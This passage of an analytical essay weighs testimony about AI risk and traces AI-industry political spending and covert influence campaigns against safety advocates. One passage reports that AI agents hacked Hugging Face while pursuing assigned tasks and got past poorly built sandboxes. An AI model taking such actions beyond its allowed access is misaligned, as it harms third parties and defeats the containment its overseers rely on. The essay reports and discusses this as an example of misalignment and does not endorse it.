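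Suppose a disinterested expert would say "safe" with probability 0.8 if AI is safe and 0.2 if it is not. The statement is four times as likely if AI is safe, so it multiplies the odds of safety by 4. A listener who started at even odds, or 50%, should move to 80%. Suppose a company with products to sell would say "safe" with probability 0.95 if AI is safe and 0.90 if it is not. Its statement multiplies the odds by only about 1.06, so the same listener should move from 50% to 51%. It would take 26 such companies, each judging independently, to match one disinterested expert.

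A company can get nearly the same result without corrupting anyone. Imagine ten independent experts, all as honest and well informed as the one above. If AI is not safe, each has a 20% chance of wrongly saying "safe", so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If AI is safe, at least one is almost certain to say so. When the company finds an expert who says "safe" and puts them on television, viewers therefore learn almost nothing about whether AI is safe, even though the expert is sincere.

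| Who says "safe" | Probability if AI is safe | Probability if it is not | Odds multiplied by | Listener moves from 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A disinterested expert | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 80% |
| A company with a stake | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| One expert whom a company picked from ten | nearly 1 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 53% |

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has such numbers for a real speaker, but they show how an interest can make testimony nearly worthless without making it evidence for the opposite claim. The company's statement still multiplies the odds by slightly more than 1, so the right response is to ignore it. Its statement that AI is safe would be evidence of danger only if the company were more likely to say so when AI was dangerous, for example because it paid for reassurance only after its own scientists had found a problem. Such things happen, but showing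 that one has happened takes evidence about that company, of the kind the tobacco industry's internal files provided.

On the same numbers, we learn more when a company does not call AI safe than when it does. The probability that a company does not is 0.05 if AI is safe and 0.10 if it isn't, so the absence of the claim doubles the odds that AI is dangerous. This reasoning fails if companies also profit from frightening people, as some of their critics believe.

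Sincere testimony can also be uninformative. If a person would call AI safe whatever happened, out of temperament or loyalty to a theory, their testimony is as uninformative as the company's. The same is true of a person who would call AI dangerous whatever happened.

An argument is different, because the listener can check its premises and logic without trusting the person who made it. Rejecting an argument because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. A real error in a cancer study would still be an error if a cigarette company pointed it out. Many statements combine an argument with claims the listener has to take on trust. When a company announces that its model is safe because internal tests found no dangerous behavior, anyone can check whether that conclusion follows, but only the company can vouch for the tests. The company's interest is a reason to discount its report of the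 tests, but not its reasoning.

### Melanie Mitchell

Melanie Mitchell is a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a nonprofit research center, and does not work for an AI company. In April 2024 she expressed two doubts to the Spanish newspaper El País, one about danger and one about priority. She said that the idea of AI getting out of control and destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative", and that putting all the focus on it distracts from "things that are really important right now".

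In the passage that Swoboda and colleagues quote, her only reason for doubting the danger is that she does not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. That is mostly testimony, so its worth depends on how readily she would change her mind. She has no product to protect, so she may come close to the disinterested expert in the calculation. But scholars have reputations and theories to defend, and a single interview can't show how much these matter to her.

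Her second doubt is an argument that others can examine. Swoboda and colleagues examined it and found no evidence for the claim, made in some versions of the Distraction Argument, that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. They thought the success of ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Readers can judge whether they are right by following their reasoning, and gain little by dwelling on Uuk's employer.

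Nothing here suggests manufactured doubt. Mitchell's remarks look like intellectual skepticism.

### Yann LeCun

LeCun's statements are harder to sort. On October 1, 2026, he told Forlini (2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*) that he did not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity and had "zero concerns" about recent incidents with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. In July, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," LeCun said, and he blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain them.

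Eleven days later he told an industry meeting in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity. He also opposed calls to slow AI development, according to a Korean news report by Park (박, 2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. So he doubts both the danger and the proposed remedy.

He has an obvious interest, because he founded AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds "world models" for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). In Seoul he said that today's AI, outside mathematics and software, mostly reproduces what people already know, and that robots will need an entirely new kind of system that can predict what to do next. That may be correct, but it is also close to a sales pitch. His denial that AI is dangerous also helps the company, though less directly, by making a slowdown less likely.

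LeCun's doubt is older than AMI Labs, so the company cannot have caused it. In September 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in "Don't Fear the Terminator", an article in Scientific American, that AI never had to evolve and therefore has no instinct to dominate anyone. But LeCun had worked at Facebook since 2013 and was its chief AI scientist at the time, so the article doesn't show that he held this view before he had a stake in the industry.

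LeCun gave the reporter and the industrial audience the same message, and nobody hid his connection to AMI Labs from either. What he tells investors and legislators would be a better test. He answered the objection about the rogue agents only in part. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate a central worry about AI with King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and found he didn't want it. An agent that does "exactly" what someone asked, and hacks another company along the way, fits that worry rather well. LeCun answers that better engineering would have prevented it, but whether that would still work on a far more capable system is an empirical question. His claims that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push" and that Amodei is "deluded" add nothing to that answer.

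LeCun's skepticism is probably sincere, but it is also partly politicized, because he uses it in public to oppose a slowdown. There is no sign that anyone else organized it or paid for it. His word alone should carry little weight, and his financial interest is only one reason. Another is that he has held his opinion through seven years of rapid progress. He may have kept it because it is right or because no evidence would change it, and his statements don't show which.

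### Marc Andreessen

In June 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay by its co-founder Marc Andreessen. He called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He wrote that AI "doesn't have goals" "because it's not alive". He also complained that people who warn of extinction offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong.

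His investments have no bearing on whether these arguments are sound. Anyone can fairly ask whether a thing has to be alive to pursue a goal, or demand a testable hypothesis. Andreessen himself wrote that it is not enough to identify the people in a debate and "impugn their motives". He then broke that principle by describing some researchers as "paid to be doomers" and telling readers to treat their statements accordingly. If someone is paid to warn people, a warning they give without reasons does deserve less weight, but their pay does not refute any reasons they give. The same is true of an investor who reassures people.

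His own stake is large. He invests in AI and has sat for years on the board of Meta, which Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, finds hard to reconcile with his campaign for small technology companies. He also advises President Trump on science and technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, a June 2026 podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS. Asking whether his optimism or his stake came first doesn't help in his case. He was already a venture capitalist in 2011, when he published his best-known essay in praise of software, and both have been public for most of the time since.

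Andreessen's purpose is easier to establish because he described it. He said he wrote the 2023 essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*). By Baum's definition, that makes the essay politicized skepticism, whether or not he believed every word.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, recorded a few weeks after the essay appeared, the host said he was wary of investors because they tend to "talk their book", meaning that they promote what they own. Andreessen later explained that he is outspoken in some periods and quiet in others because people who run or invest in companies have responsibilities, and what he says has to be "palatable for the people who rely on me". He did not say that he makes claims he disbelieves. But if he keeps unwelcome opinions to himself,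 his public statements are a selection, and a listener should treat them like the testimony of an expert whom a company picked from ten.

His message varies somewhat with the audience, though this is not the kind of contradiction that the ExxonMobil documents revealed. In April 2026, just after his firm had raised $15 billion, he told a podcast for software engineers that AI had reached agents and "recursive self-improvement", according to Latent Space's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means AI that makes itself better, and it is one of the steps by which AI safety advocates expect humans to lose control. In the 2023 essay he had written that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. The two statements are compatible, since a machine might improve itself without wanting anything, and AI had also changed a great deal in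 the three years between them. In June 2026 he told the think tank's audience that regulation and policy were among the main barriers to progress, according to the summary in *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026).

Andreessen also pays for politics on a large scale, which LeCun and Mitchell are not known to do. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that he and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the group's aim as discouraging politicians from regulating AI. The gifts appear in public filings, so they were not hidden. An essay signed by an investor is open advocacy, and readers can discount it for themselves. Whether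 the $50 million bought manufactured doubt depends on what the super PAC told voters, particularly whether it disputed the risk at all.

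## What the AI industry's election money paid for

To judge whether Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's $50 million paid for manufactured doubt, a researcher needs both campaign finance filings to trace the money and collections of advertisements to see what voters heard.

### How to follow the money

A super PAC must report its donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces US campaign finance law. It must also file faster reports on larger sums spent for or against a candidate. The deadline is 48 hours for $10,000 or more, and 24 hours for $1,000 or more in the last 20 days before an election, according to *Late money*, PaidForPolitics' running list of these reports. The form has fields for the payee, the purpose, the candidate, and whether the money supports or opposes that candidate. For example, the *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) from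 Americans for Prosperity Action, a conservative group, lists $262,500 paid to a firm in Brooklyn, Iowa, for canvassing in Alaska's Senate race.

The filings don't include the advertisements. They list only the first company a committee paid, and that company may pass the money on. The original donors can also be hidden if the money came through a dark-money group, a nonprofit that spends on politics without naming its donors. Transfers between committees can lead to double counting. The super PAC Leading the Future gave $20 million each to two affiliates, so anyone who adds up the receipts of all three will count that $40 million twice.

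Google's Ads Transparency Center lets anyone watch the political videos that ran on Google's services and see which committee bought them, but not who funded the committee. It doesn't include mailers, text messages or ads that ran elsewhere. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of the big technology companies, keeps its own library of AI super PAC ads, *Elections 2026* (2026), but says it cannot catalog every digital ad.

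Companies that lobby Congress also file quarterly reports listing how much they spent and which bills they lobbied on. They don't have to disclose which side they took or what they said. Lobbying on a state bill appears only in that state's records.

### The two networks and Meta

Most of the AI industry's money in the 2026 congressional elections went through two rival networks. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Public First, started some months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, traced the donations and transfers for the investigative organization Bellingcat, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, collected the spending figures after the vote.

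| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna; Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders | Anthropic |
| Sum from those donors | $125 million | $40 million, to the network's nonprofit |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit that need not name donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

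Leading the Future itself gave a higher total in April 2026, announcing that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference may come from other donors or from money given directly to Build American AI.

Public First's money is harder to trace because most of it passes through a nonprofit. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, Sledge (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions on the condition that none of it go toward elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the super PAC side. Koltai's figures show that the nonprofit passed about $24 million to its three super PACs. Since the nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, outsiders can't tell whose money that was. The side that favors regulation is no more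 transparent than its opponents, and in this respect it is somewhat less so.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the industry's gifts to super PACs and dark-money groups at more than $180 million. The center, which campaigns for stricter election finance rules, says the purpose is to drown out ordinary voters' concerns. The total reflects how much AI companies and their investors wanted a say. Because it combines Anthropic's money with that of the people Anthropic was trying to defeat, it would be a mistake to quote it as the sum spent against regulation.

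Meta focused mainly on state elections. In 2025 it set up one committee for California and another for other states, and in February 2026 The New York Times reported that the company planned to spend $65 million on state races. The totals for Congress don't include this money, so a reader who searches only federal records will underestimate Meta's election spending.

### The Delaware companies

In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center alleged in an FEC complaint that Leading the Future's two affiliates, American Mission and Think Big, had each sent more than 90% of their spending, over $10 million in total so far that year, to two Delaware corporations. Both corporations had registered on the same day in 2025 and listed mail centers as their locations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). By late October the network had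 routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to the summary of Sledge's analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The super PACs deny wrongdoing.

The filings name the donors, but the arrangement hides the firms that made the ads and sent the messages. This matters because the tobacco companies relied on spokespeople whose funding the audience didn't know about, and a payment to a Delaware shell would not reveal whether anyone had hired such people. The missing names justify further questions, but they aren't evidence either way.

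### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most money went to one Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most advanced AI models to have safety plans and report serious incidents. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge, whose count is slightly lower, found that the two networks spent $21.3 million on the race, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries.

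Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. Bores had almost twice as much AI-related money behind him as against him, so money alone can't explain the result. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's attackers did not obviously get a friendlier member of Congress.

They may have been trying to deter other legislators from writing similar bills. Both Sledge and the Campaign Legal Center trace the strategy to Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish candidates who favored strict rules and reward those who did not. Leading the Future's record fits this pattern. By July 2026 it had spent $8 million opposing Democrats and nothing opposing Republicans, according to the tracker run by Citation Needed, a newsletter on technology and politics. Nearly all of that must have gone against Bores.

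The ads linked Bores to immigration enforcement contracts held by his former employer, the data company Palantir, though he had left in 2019, according to AI CERTs, a training company that followed the race on its blog. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's early backers, co-founded Palantir, so the network's funders presumably didn't consider the connection disqualifying. The ads also attacked Bores's law as bad for innovation and jobs. This race was an exception because AI was part of the message, but the ads warned about the law's economic effects rather than claiming that AI is safe.

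### The November results

After the primaries, Leading the Future became cautious. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

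The AI super PACs in the two networks spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either side lost. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had conceded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

Win rates from earlier in the year had looked much better. CNBC counted 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future, of whom 25 had won their primaries and one had lost. Such figures mean little when a group can choose its races, because giving small sums to certain winners produces an impressive record whether or not the money changes any votes. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

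The November losses are almost as hard to interpret. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning, but about two thirds of that money came from crypto. Republicans in general also had a terrible year. According to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), 91% of general election spending by HMP, the main super PAC of the House Democrats, backed a winner, compared with 4% for its Republican counterpart, CLF. A Republican backed by AI money would probably have done badly without it.

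There is better evidence that voters disliked the industry's data centers, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, Stan reports. But someone can vote against a data center because of electricity prices and have no opinion about superintelligence.

### What the advertisements talked about

Koltai analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns for and against candidates in the midterms. Leading the Future had funded two groups whose ads took opposite positions on MAGA, President Trump's movement. Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission praised Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates also ran ads in Texas that were friendly or hostile to Trump depending on which party's voters they targeted.

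None of those ads mentioned AI, and Koltai found that the networks' ads often did not mention it. Months earlier, in April, the Texas Tribune (2026) reported that most ads run by AI super PACs did not explicitly mention AI. During the primaries, a syndicated news story on ArcaMax also said both networks largely avoided the subject.

The likely reason is that voters distrusted AI. In a Gallup poll that the Campaign Legal Center cites, 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. An ad reassuring voters about AI would have reminded them that an industry they distrusted was backing the candidate. The cigarette makers had addressed the cancer scare directly in 1954 because they had to keep millions of customers from quitting. Leading the Future needed only a friendly Congress, so it could benefit from people who voted for its candidates because of immigration, even if they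 still worried about AI.

AI came up in the campaign mostly as a target. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding technology companies to account. It counted only two ads mentioning Big Tech from Democrats and their allies between 2020 and 2024. The group is partisan and hoped to persuade Democrats that this was a winning message. Most of the ads the report describes were about the cost of living or corruption, though a few candidates warned of AI's dangers. In North Carolina, one ad attacked Laurie Buckhout simply for having an AI super PAC's support.

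One early report suggests that Leading the Future meant to do more than elect sympathetic candidates. Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election* quotes The Washington Post, which in August 2025 described the group's goal as "to quash a philosophical debate" about AI overpowering humanity. The phrase is the newspaper's, not the group's. Even if it is accurate, defeating candidates who raise a subject is a different method from telling the public that there is nothing to worry about. Donors can fund such a campaign without doubting the risk. Brockman called for AI safeguards in October 2026 while funding a group that opposes regulation, according to a Reuters report that Koltai cites.

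The filings and the ads show an attempt to buy influence. The ads concealed an interest, since a viewer in Utah would not have guessed that AI investors were paying to praise McAdams for opposing MAGA. But manufactured doubt has to at least make AI's risks look unsettled, and an ad that never mentions AI cannot do that. The likeliest place to find such an argument is Build American AI, which Leading the Future created to run ads about policy instead of candidates. Its announced message, first reported in Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), was that Washington should regulate AI and the states should not. A person can believe that and still think AI is extremely dangerous. The group also paid social media influencers, which the filings would not have revealed.

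### What opponents said about SB 1047

Opponents of California's SB 1047 had to discuss AI safety in 2024 because they were arguing against an AI safety bill. Some of their claims about the bill were wrong, which is different from casting doubt on a risk. Anyone can check such claims the same day by reading the bill.

Venture capital firms spread the claim that SB 1047 would send startup founders to jail. The claim grew out of a clause in early versions of the bill that required developers to certify certain facts about their safety measures under penalty of perjury. Perjury is the crime of knowingly lying in a sworn statement, so a founder who honestly failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it. The penalties for breaking the bill's safety rules were civil, meaning fines and court orders. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, disputed the claim in an open letter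 to Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, listed it among the misrepresentations of the bill. The legislature removed the perjury clause anyway in August 2024.

Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford University, made a subtler mistake that month in Fortune. Li objected that the bill required a "kill switch", and that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if somebody might delete it. The bill did require developers to be able to shut a model down, but only the copies they still controlled, not copies that others had downloaded. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's startup, World Labs. The investment is relevant, but it doesn't show that the firm asked for the article, and plenty of researchers without investors shared the worry about the bill's effect on freely downloadable models.

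A third complaint was that the bill would crush small companies. Its main rules applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to versions of those models that someone had spent more than $10 million adapting. Few startups came near either figure, so it was false to say that the bill regulated small startups directly. Opponents reasonably replied that startups depend on models that large companies give away, and that a company facing new liability might stop giving them away. That is a prediction about the bill's effects, and no one can refute it by quoting the bill.

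The people who made these claims mostly spoke for themselves and had an obvious stake; investors, for example, wrote as investors. OpenAI also opposed the bill under its own name, arguing mainly that AI needed federal rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. That argument doesn't misdescribe anything or deny the danger.

The letter to Newsom from Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress also expressed doubt about the risk itself, as did Martin Casado's complaint about "hypotheticals". Both served to stop a law, so they were at least partly politicized. Casado's firm stood to gain from stopping it, and he argued the firm's case openly. Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley and had reasons to worry about the bill whether or not any company encouraged her. Calling the letter manufactured would require evidence that someone with a stake organized it, such as a draft from a lobbyist or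 a payment tied to the signatures. A campaign donation would not be enough, because companies also give to politicians who already agree with them.

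## How hidden campaigns against AI safety advocates were traced

The opponents of SB 1047 mostly spoke under their own names. In 2026 investigators found that other people were attacking AI safety advocates, whom opponents call "doomers", through invented reporters, fake accounts and influencers who did not disclose that they were being paid. Anyone who suspects such a campaign has to show that the posts have a common origin and then find out who paid for them, which is usually much harder.

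Much of the tracing appeared in Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, which is an AI safety nonprofit, according to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*. The group regularly criticizes AI companies, so it takes a side in this dispute. Its writers usually publish the links, code and posts behind a finding, so readers can check the evidence themselves. Their conclusions about who paid need more caution, especially when no one outside the group has confirmed them.

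### The news site with AI-generated reporters

In April 2026, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, received an email from a "Michael Chen" asking for comment on a Tennessee AI bill for a publication called The Wire by Acutus. Chen would accept only written answers. Calvin forwarded the email to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project. Johnston searched for a reporter of that name at Acutus and found nobody.

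Acutus had published 94 articles in less than four months, without bylines or named editors. Johnston then ran them all through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and reported the results in Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*. Pangram classed 69% of the articles as fully AI-generated and another 28% as partly so.

Detectors make mistakes, so he also read the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. It included an editor's form with instructions for an "AI interviewer" and a button labeled "Generate Story Draft". A database that anyone could open recorded how the operators checked each article. The median time between resolving the first problem and the last was 44 seconds, and the median wait before publication was another 10 seconds. The operators published 42 articles that an automated reviewer had marked as needing revision.

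This is strong evidence that software wrote the articles and that "Michael Chen" was not a real reporter. But some of the people in the articles were real. Tom's Hardware reported that the fake writers had gathered genuine quotes, presumably from people who thought they were talking to a journalist.

None of this identifies the customer. Johnston linked the site to Targeted Victory, a political consulting firm that he places at the center of Leading the Future's operation. His headline said that "OpenAI's super PAC appears to be funding it". Leading the Future replied that it had not known about the platform and did not use it. It said a "third-party vendor" had apparently used the platform and no longer worked for the group. Obsolete, a journalist's newsletter about the AI industry, reproduces the statement.

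The reply is valuable confirmation because it came from the accused. Leading the Future accepted that a firm it paid had used the site, and disputed only that it had known. That denial is plausible, since a contractor can act without an honest client's knowledge, but a client can also hire contractors to avoid learning how they get results. Acutus also published articles on pharmacy reform, franchising and cryptocurrency, so the site may have had several customers, most of them with no interest in AI.

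### Build American AI's influencers and supporters

About a week later Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers and politics, exposed another campaign in WIRED. She learned of it because people running it tried to recruit her. According to Obsolete's account of the article, marketing agencies were offering influencers deals, for example $5,000 for one TikTok video. A staff member at one agency, SM4, said that the client was Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit. The aim was to present China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* lists the dangers that the influencers were supposed to discuss, including lost jobs, data privacy and national security.

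Someone working on the campaign named the client, which is about as direct as evidence of such a link gets. This evidence is also independent of the Midas Project. But an offer to one journalist does not show how many influencers accepted or how many of them told their followers they were paid.

The extent of OpenAI's involvement is less clear. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company had no corporate affiliation with either group and had "not provided funding or any other support to them". The company says that its president, Greg Brockman, supports Leading the Future in a personal capacity. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, helped set up the super PAC and says he is not involved in its daily decisions. In June, Build American AI's director, Nathan Leamer, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a reporter, and OpenAI denied it again. The evidence shows that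 OpenAI's president funded the network and that another senior executive helped create it, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI paid the influencers.

Build American AI also claimed more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* examined the group's advertising in the public records that Google and Meta keep. By the beginning of March, ads asking people to sign up had received between 10 and 12 million views and cost between $500,000 and $600,000, or roughly a dollar per supporter. People who sign up after seeing an ad may well sincerely support the group, but a legislator who hears the figure should know that it partly reflects how much the group spent on advertising.

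### The account that posed as an AI safety advocate

In June, Lorenz and Johnston connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked AI safety advocates. The other, "John Doomer", posed as an advocate, making it a sock puppet (an account run by someone pretending to be someone else).

John Doomer's posts made the advocates look dangerous or absurd. The account's operator claimed that an AI apocalypse was less than 12 months away and boasted of mailing dryer lint to technology companies to sabotage their cooling systems. One post combined a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". Two weeks after that post, someone attacked the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a Molotov cocktail. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that Lehane had blamed the attack on incendiary rhetoric from "doomers".

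A fake advocate who posts about rifles supplies evidence for that accusation. The timing does not mean the attacker had seen the post, or that Lehane knew who was behind the account. But the episode shows why an investigator should check whether an extreme statement comes from the side it discredits.

The evidence about who ran the accounts is weaker than some of the reporting suggests. The headline of The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* states as fact that the super PAC paid, but the text ties the accounts only to "people connected to" the super PAC. It adds that almost everyone who spread the posts was affiliated with Leading the Future, including Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, and that the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon also shared them. Sharing a post does not prove that someone paid for it, though it is suspicious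 if hardly anyone else shares it.

Leading the Future's statement about a vendor was about the news site, so it does not settle who controlled these accounts. OpenAI wrote in June that it neither directs the super PAC's activities nor has "visibility into their operations". The Tech Oversight Project and the Midas Project both campaign against the industry, so one repeating the other's claims adds little evidence, and Lorenz's part in the investigation adds more.

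Leamer, by contrast, attacks critics of AI under his own name. The newsletter Nonzero points out that his X profile describes him as a "Suburban Dad" who works on technology and public policy, without mentioning Build American AI. The omission is coy, but a reader can find his employer in a minute, which nobody could have done for John Doomer.

### The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic, posted on September 8, drew far more views than similar earlier warnings. Fortune (2026) reports that it passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million.

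Critics soon suggested that the resignation was a stunt to promote Anthropic. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in reply that he had left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That weakens the suspicion about his own motives, if his account is true.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, investigated whether the wider reaction was spontaneous. Using AI tools, he searched X for keywords and collected more than 10,000 posts. He identified dozens of accounts that promoted the criticism and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Posts making each attack increased sharply just after Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for slower development.

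Much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House or the industry. They included Leading the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, the *All-In* podcast, the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, and Innovation Council Action, a dark-money advocacy group linked to Trump's adviser David Sacks.

Johnston also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties to the industry, such as Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams. A few critics on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, dismissed the fears as industry hype. Both groups are evidence against the theory that the industry produced the reaction, and Johnston deserves credit for including them.

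His method shows which accounts were loud, but not how much of the public's criticism they caused. He searched for particular attacks and examined who had made them, so he had no comparison with ordinary users who were skeptical for their own reasons. The sudden rise doesn't show coordination either, because tens of millions of people had just read the same alarming post and their replies would have arrived together anyway. Shared drafts, tracked links or payments would be better evidence.

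Most of the organizations posted under their own names, so this was open advocacy, despite the high volume of posts. Johnston acknowledged that AI safety advocates also have well-funded groups, and concluded that the charge of running a paid campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

The White House took part openly. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026), published by Semafor on September 17, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many AI safety donors and researchers belong to it. The White House shared a post from a Pentagon account saying that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Around the same time, President Trump wrote that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

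These posts came from official accounts, so nobody had to trace them. The motive remains uncertain. Sacks's links to an industry-friendly group give critics a reason to ask whether outsiders shaped the campaign, but they do not show that a company wrote or requested any of the memes.

### The fake accounts that defended Nvidia

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, was at the center of a separate dispute over whether American companies should sell advanced chips to China. On January 15, 2026, the day after Trump formally approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, conservative influencers began attacking a bill that would have required a review of such exports. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* treats the similarity of their posts as a sign of a common source, which it probably was. But lobbyists regularly send talking points to friendly commentators,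 often without paying them, so similar wording is poor evidence of payment.

Johnston's November article for Model Republic, *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers*, identifies more than 400 apparent sock puppets on X, Bluesky and Reddit. Their operators posed as day traders, a nurse's aide and a pencil-sketch artist, among others. X listed about 80% of the accounts as American but warned that the location might be wrong for nearly all of those, which suggests that the operators were hiding their locations. Six accounts made the same point about Nvidia's newest chips in nearly the same words.

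Since November 2025 the network had posted thousands of times about AI chips, mostly against export controls. Dozens of its accounts had replied more than 100 times to Chris McGuire, a former security official who wants stricter limits. They also insulted members of both parties in Congress.

The network also supported one side in Sudan's civil war, so it looks like a business with several clients. Johnston traced it to an Israeli influence operation that claims to have closed. He did not establish who paid for the posts about chips. An Nvidia spokesperson said the company had recently learned of the accounts and had tried and failed to find their source. Nvidia benefited from the posts, but so did its investors and everyone else who makes money from selling chips to China.

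### How tracking links exposed an influencer network

Six days later the Midas Project published its most detailed tracing work. In Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, Philip Dowdell used links in the posts of more than 80 influencers on X to connect them to one marketing firm, Urban Legend.

The influencers had urged their followers to read various articles. A follower who clicked on one of the links usually took a detour that was too quick to notice:

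1. The post contained a shortened address from bit.ly, a common link-shortening service.
2. Bit.ly sent the follower's browser to an address at mycreator.studio, which carried a code for the influencer and the campaign.
3. That address forwarded the browser to the article.

Most websites count clicks. This case stood out because an intermediary counted them instead of the website that published the article. A publisher wants to know how many readers arrive, but a firm that pays influencers by results also needs to know which influencer sent them.

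Dowdell had two independent reasons to connect mycreator.studio with Urban Legend. First, WIRED had reported in 2022 that the firm used a different address, exc.to, for its campaigns, and exc.to links had been passing through mycreator.studio since 2021. An influencer who confirmed to WIRED that they had a contract with Urban Legend used such links. Second, many of the links led to pages whose addresses listed "urban_legend" as the source of the visit, and Dowdell found none that listed another source without also listing Urban Legend.

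The connection to Urban Legend is strong. If several marketing firms shared the tracking system, some of the links should have named another firm and not Urban Legend. Dowdell found no such link in more than 8,000 posts that used the system, most of them unrelated to AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

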